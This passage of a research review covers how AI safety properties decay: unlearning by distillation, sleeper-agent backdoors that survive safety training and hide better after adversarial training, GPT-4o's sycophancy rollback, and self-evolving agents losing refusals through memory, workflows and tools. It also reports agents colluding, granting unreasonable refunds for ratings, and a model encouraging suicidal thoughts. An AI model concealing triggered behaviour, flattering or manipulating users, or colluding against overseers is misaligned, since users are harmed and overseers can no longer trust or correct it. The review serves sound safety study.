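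The suppressed teacher probably still has weights that can multiply, along with changes that keep it from giving the answer. The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, which are close to random guessing on multiplication problems, so training does not push the student to develop the ability. In a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee likewise says that the student relearns slowly because it never built the structure that makes relearning fast.

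The method works only if the teacher's probabilities don't reveal the ability. In arithmetic, disrupting the teacher's internal activity left it with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and distilling from it gave less protection. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to write children's stories involving trees, but the student distilled from it still relearned the ability easily.

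Removing the unwanted text from the distillation data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities and a developer wants the student to learn about only one. Even if the data mentions only the permitted city, an ordinary teacher will still assign a high probability to the other city where the name appears, and the student will learn about it from those probabilities.

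One commenter argued that Unlearn-and-Distill amounts to data filtering. A suppressed model produces noise on text it classifies as harmful and behaves normally elsewhere, so a developer could instead train a classifier on a few labeled examples and use it to skip the harmful text. The researchers replied that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text may also matter, but they hadn't tested this. Their method needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, but the commenter's alternative might need equally few.

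### Paying for part of a fresh start

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is a set of random weights, α controls the amount of damage and β the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. The undamaged suppressed model then serves as the teacher until the student recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted tasks. Lee and colleagues call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

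UNDO also works without noise (β = 0), when it damages the model only by shrinking every weight by the same factor. This shrinking destroys no information, because multiplying the weights back up would restore the suppressed model exactly. Shrinking must therefore help by making the model perform so badly that distillation has to rebuild much of it.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness by comparing how well a model relearned the unwanted task with how well two reference models did. For example, if retraining brings the suppressed model to 80% on the task and a model trained on filtered data to 50%, a model that reaches 65% has 50% of the possible robustness. More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. The relationship between damage and robustness was roughly linear for Korean, while in arithmetic the benefit became substantial only at α = 0.55 and above. At its strongest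 setting, UNDO matched data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation.

The commenter found this disappointing, since even 50% robustness took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. The researchers agreed that this is a lot of computation. They were also surprised that full distillation took about as much as pretraining, and suspected that they had trained the original models too briefly or chosen poor distillation settings. The percentages may therefore not carry over to large models.

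The method worked poorly on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Google had trained it on 2 trillion tokens, but Lee and colleagues could use only 300 million to repair it, or 0.015% as many. The table shows the model's accuracy on the MMLU exam after repair.

| Damage, α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

A score of 25% is no better than guessing, so Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 in the main test, which measured hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed the return of this knowledge, but it balanced protection and general ability only about as well as competing methods did. They attribute this to the short repair, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would give a large model the protection seen in the small ones.

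Lee's essay concludes that robust unlearning may be impossible without a lot of compute, because one set of weights supports many abilities. Removing an ability seems to require damaging the model, but damage doesn't guarantee removal. Some results from 2026 are more hopeful. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance to relearning depends on which weights unlearning changes, as well as how much it changes them. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one method made the forgotten answers almost as hard to extract as they would be from a model never trained on them, and they stayed that way throughout retraining. But this retraining used only a tenth of the forgotten data, so it may have been a weaker test than Lee and colleagues' was.

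Resistance to relearning can also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions made with two methods that left general behavior mostly intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behavior.

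### What a fresh student can still inherit

These experiments suggest that developers who want a constraint to last are better off training a student from random weights than fine-tuning a copy of an unconstrained model. The fine-tuned copy still has the old abilities, though hidden, and further training can bring them back. The student has no hidden abilities to recover, provided its teacher's outputs didn't reveal them.

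Most distillation doesn't offer this protection because the student has usually already been pretrained, as the company assistant that Thinking Machines repaired had been. According to the forum post, developers who distill into a new network typically do so before teaching it how an assistant should behave. The student's refusals then come from later fine-tuning and hide whatever it learned during distillation. Lee and colleagues tested missing abilities, not refusals, so their results don't show that a refusal would last longer in a fresh student.

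In the essay, Lee speculates that distillation could also help with a model that behaves well while hiding bad aims, because a fresh student would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be". In support, Lee cites research on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same weights.

That condition has since turned out to be unnecessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small Pythia models a favorite animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained other models, the students, on those numbers. The table shows how many students favored the animal more than every control student did, and how much their probability of naming it typically exceeded a matched control's.

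| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Different starting weights made the transfer much weaker but didn't prevent it. With on-policy distillation, preferences also passed between different models, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* describes traits that passed to a pretrained student even after researchers removed every example that mentioned them.

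All of Tang and colleagues' students had some pretraining, and the least trained acquired almost nothing. In the on-policy runs, students taken from step 2,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps barely responded to well-trained teachers, but students from step 4,000 did respond. If other models develop in the same way, a student that starts from random weights would start responding to its teacher early in a long distillation.

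These results are consistent with the arithmetic experiments if transfer depends on the information in the teacher's probabilities. The suppressed teacher's predictions on multiplication problems contained almost none of the ability. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities did carry the preference, even when the text didn't mention animals. When the student learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer and nearly eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. A deceptive model's probabilities might also carry its aims while its text looks harmless, so a fresh start alone wouldn't ensure an honest student.

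### Implanted behaviors that outlast safety training

Safety training can also fail to remove behavior that researchers deliberately planted. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, then applied the usual safety methods. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts, the behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke misbehavior. Adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behavior better. Larger models tended to retain it more.

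Ordinary safety training rarely includes the cue, so its objective doesn't directly affect what the model does when the cue appears. The cued behavior could still be lost, since the NetHack agents lost skills they weren't practicing.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that deception that arises on its own would be considerably harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues' experiment can't establish this because they deliberately trained the behavior in, which could make it either more or less durable than behavior that emerged by itself.

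Follow-up work has made the original finding look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether the behavior survived depended on the model and on how the researchers had implanted it, and some details of the implanting had the opposite effect from the one reported in 2024. The researchers now think that lasting behavior may be harder to implant than the original paper suggested. In a related comparison, the behavior persisted more in the smaller model than in the larger one.

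Even unrelated training can remove an implanted behavior. Researchers tested this on 15 such behaviors by training the models to talk like pirates. In some models, this removed the behavior with little loss of mathematical ability. In models where the behavior was more persistent, it became only about a quarter less frequent, on average, by the time mathematics performance had fallen by 10%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), behavior implanted during pretraining also survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

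In the replication, an implanted behavior also sometimes disappeared early in retraining and then returned as the same retraining continued. A developer who tested the model only while the behavior was absent would have concluded that the retraining had removed it.

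## Systems that keep changing after release

Companies often retrain models that people already use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year as a ChatGPT model, and withdrew one in April 2025 because it made the assistant flatter its users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users complained that the model supported even delusional and destructive ideas.

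OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. On Sunday night, in response to what it had seen so far, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the problem.

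Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays in place. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 2% of the time when only the main reward counts. This rises to 14% when user ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, and to 60% when they make up two fifths.

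OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes measurements of flattery or separate tests of each change, and neither mentions a KL penalty, so it's unclear whether an anchor to the earlier model failed or was never used.

OpenAI's standard pre-release tests generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since said that it will test for flattery before each release and let behavior problems block a launch.

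Restoring the old version brought back the old behavior but, unlike a repair through distillation, also discarded whatever was good in the update.

### Changed behavior and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

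*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the study's first version showed a change in GPT-4's behavior, not the loss of ability that many readers had inferred. The June model had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's score on the programming problems had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June.

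The first version had also tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30 and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model "composite", so both were mostly guessing. The revised study included composites and still found a large drop, but about four fifths of the composites in its range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to spot. The March model may have classified the easy composites correctly and guessed on the rest.

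### Agents that retrain themselves

A *self-evolving agent* changes itself in response to its experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Only changes to the weights alter the trained policy.

Absolute Zero changes a model's weights by having it invent coding problems and learn by solving them. All the models tested became less safe after this training. In two models with 7 billion parameters, tested every 10 steps over 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

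Shao and colleagues then gave one of the Absolute Zero models safety training. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. This model had started as a base model without assistant training, so the result is weak evidence of how well safety training can restore a chat model's refusals.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) took three small chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them for 500 steps with EVOL-RL, which uses reinforcement learning on problems the model generates. The table shows how often the models refused.

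| Model | Before | After 500 steps, no anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, and training with Absolute Zero had a similar effect. These losses are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. These models were smaller and trained on problems they generated themselves, but the experiments don't show whether either difference caused the larger losses.

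To prevent the loss, Liu and colleagues anchored a small part of each model's internal activity. They split the activity into many features and selected the less than 2% that contributed most to refusals. Switching off these features in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. During self-training, a penalty kept activity in the selected features close to its original pattern, and refusals stayed above 95%.

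The protection also made the Llama model refuse harmless requests, up to 18% of them at the setting the researchers recommend. The paper gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its comparison of strengths, 0.5 produced only about 90% refusals, so 0.1 is unlikely to have produced more than 95%. The researchers compared their anchor with a safety reward, which protected refusals less well, but not with an ordinary KL penalty on harmful requests.

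In a longer test, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model kept its refusal rate above 95% for up to 5,000 steps, although the researchers had chosen the features only once, before training. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that blocking a fixed set of directions in the weights will eventually fail. This penalty instead measures activity and can correct it however the weights have moved. The penalty stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens once it is removed.

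### Memories that weaken refusals

An agent can also learn by saving notes about past tasks and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. If M(x) stands for the notes it retrieves for a task x, the agent responds with

$$y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,M(x))$$

Because the weights θ never change, a KL divergence measured on prompts without the notes would stay at zero, even if the agent behaved very differently with the notes.

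Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a collection of real software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

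A longer prompt might itself distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents collect notes from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. In a control condition, they replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful tasks.

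| Model | No notes | With notes | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase. In a simulated household, notes raised the rate by 2.6 to 8.9 points. Retrieving more notes at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless.

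The notes describe how to complete tasks and contain no examples of refusing, much like ordinary fine-tuning data. But some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than weaker refusals. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where notes turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which had previously stopped it from completing the task.

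In the household test, the rate of harmful actions rose quickly and then stayed high, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding notes about refused tasks limited the decline but also lowered success on harmless tasks. Dark experience replay, which stores examples of refusals during fine-tuning, similarly lowered success on harmless tasks.

Memory can also change behavior suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it with 10 questions every 10 rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each test had only 10 questions, so the timing of the collapse is more informative than the exact rates.

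In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, leading models often repeated such actions against the interests of users or the business. They never did so in the cases without memory.

Clearing the memory should restore the original behavior, since the model then receives the same input as before. But it would also remove useful experience, and it wouldn't undo changes the agent had already made to files or programs. If a developer later trained the model on records of the agent's work, the changed behavior could pass from the memory into the weights and survive a memory reset.

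*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) provides further evidence that the stored material matters. It tested agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. A saved procedure can include an unsafe step along with the useful ones, but that step does harm only if the agent retrieves and reuses it.

### Workflows and tools

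An agent can become less safe even if its model refuses just as often on each attempt. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds. The original workflow generated one answer with Qwen2.5-72B, while the final one generated three and selected the best. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Selection could explain most of this drop. If the three attempts were independent and the system always preferred an answer to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. That has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, which would raise the expected figure, so other effects may have contributed. An instruction to consider safety when choosing among the attempts raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

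A tool that is safe for its original task may be unsafe for another. In one example, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The program removed names and phone numbers but left ages and postal codes, which could help identify patients. Across 25 test cases and eight models, agents that created and reused tools acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The tests did not compare them with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so this figure measures poor security practice rather than drift.

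### When experience overrides training

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience in the prompt can override habits learned in training. They trained Qwen3-4B with either DPO or GRPO to use a programming tool for mathematics. The models then solved a growing number of easy problems, for which they rarely needed the tool, before attempting hard ones. The weights stayed fixed while the history in the prompt changed. The table shows results on the hard problems.

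| Model | Tool use at start | After five rounds | Accuracy at start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The GRPO model ended up using the tool less than the model without this training. So an agent can lose a behavior it learned in training within a few rounds, even though the weights that produced it haven't changed.

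The rewards don't support Han and colleagues' description of this as a shift towards self-interested strategies. Using the tool reduced the reward by 0.5 units compared with reasoning without it, while a correct answer to a hard problem added 5 units. By using the tool less, the GRPO model gained about 0.2 units per problem but lost 0.7 through lower accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the models carried a habit that worked on easy problems over to hard ones, where it lowered their reward.

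In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided whether to collude. Successful collusion increased an agent's capital by 20%, failed collusion reduced it by 20%, and not colluding left it unchanged, so colluding was worthwhile if it was more likely than not to succeed. When four colluders were enough, the collusion rate was 76.8% without special training, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The rate then rose over three rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures lowered the rate, often almost to zero.

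Experience can therefore reinforce or weaken trained behavior, depending on what the environment rewards. In a third experiment, on bargaining, a model trained with DPO kept to its assigned role through six rounds, while violations by the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increased.

### Checking each update

*SEABench* (2026) found 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by self-evolving agents, and 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that had not evolved. Only the evolved agent failed on 514 tasks, and only the unevolved agent failed on 242, so self-evolution also prevented some failures. The tasks came from a procedure designed to stress the agents, so these rates don't estimate how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

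The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking safety when an agent adopts an update and again when it reuses the result. The second check matters in cases like the program that removed personal details, which became a problem only when the agent applied it to medical records.

Such checks are hard to make accurate. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards reduced the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time. They apparently helped by making the agent accept fewer updates, not by identifying harmful ones more accurately. A strong KL penalty involves a similar trade-off. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide a large total change, as with a moving reference in reinforcement learning.

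### Drift within a conversation

Even without saved memory, a model's behavior can change during a long conversation, because each reply depends on everything before it. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the KL divergence between each test model and a fixed reference, GPT-4.1. In one task, a model had to keep to a format and a formal tone while the user made increasingly contradictory requests. In another, it played a customer with a particular goal, such as changing a flight.

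The divergence mostly leveled off over 8 to 10 turns. Reminding the models of the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally reduced it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated long-run level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls the models back, because divergence tended to fall after it had been high. But random variation around a constant level would produce the same pattern, since an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one. The reference is also a different model, so much of the divergence may reflect permanent differences between the two. Comparing each model with its own behavior at the start of the conversation would measure drift more directly.

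The subject of a conversation also affects how closely a model keeps to its assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They defined an axis running from the average of these roles to the models' usual assistant character, then tracked the models' positions on it during conversations. Programming and practical questions kept the models close to the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, and questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature, moved the models away from that end.

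This movement predicted harmful or bizarre responses. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

Limiting the models' activity to its normal range along the axis reduced such responses without retraining and without reducing the models' measured abilities. The limit works as an anchor during use, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off would leave the models as prone to drift as before.
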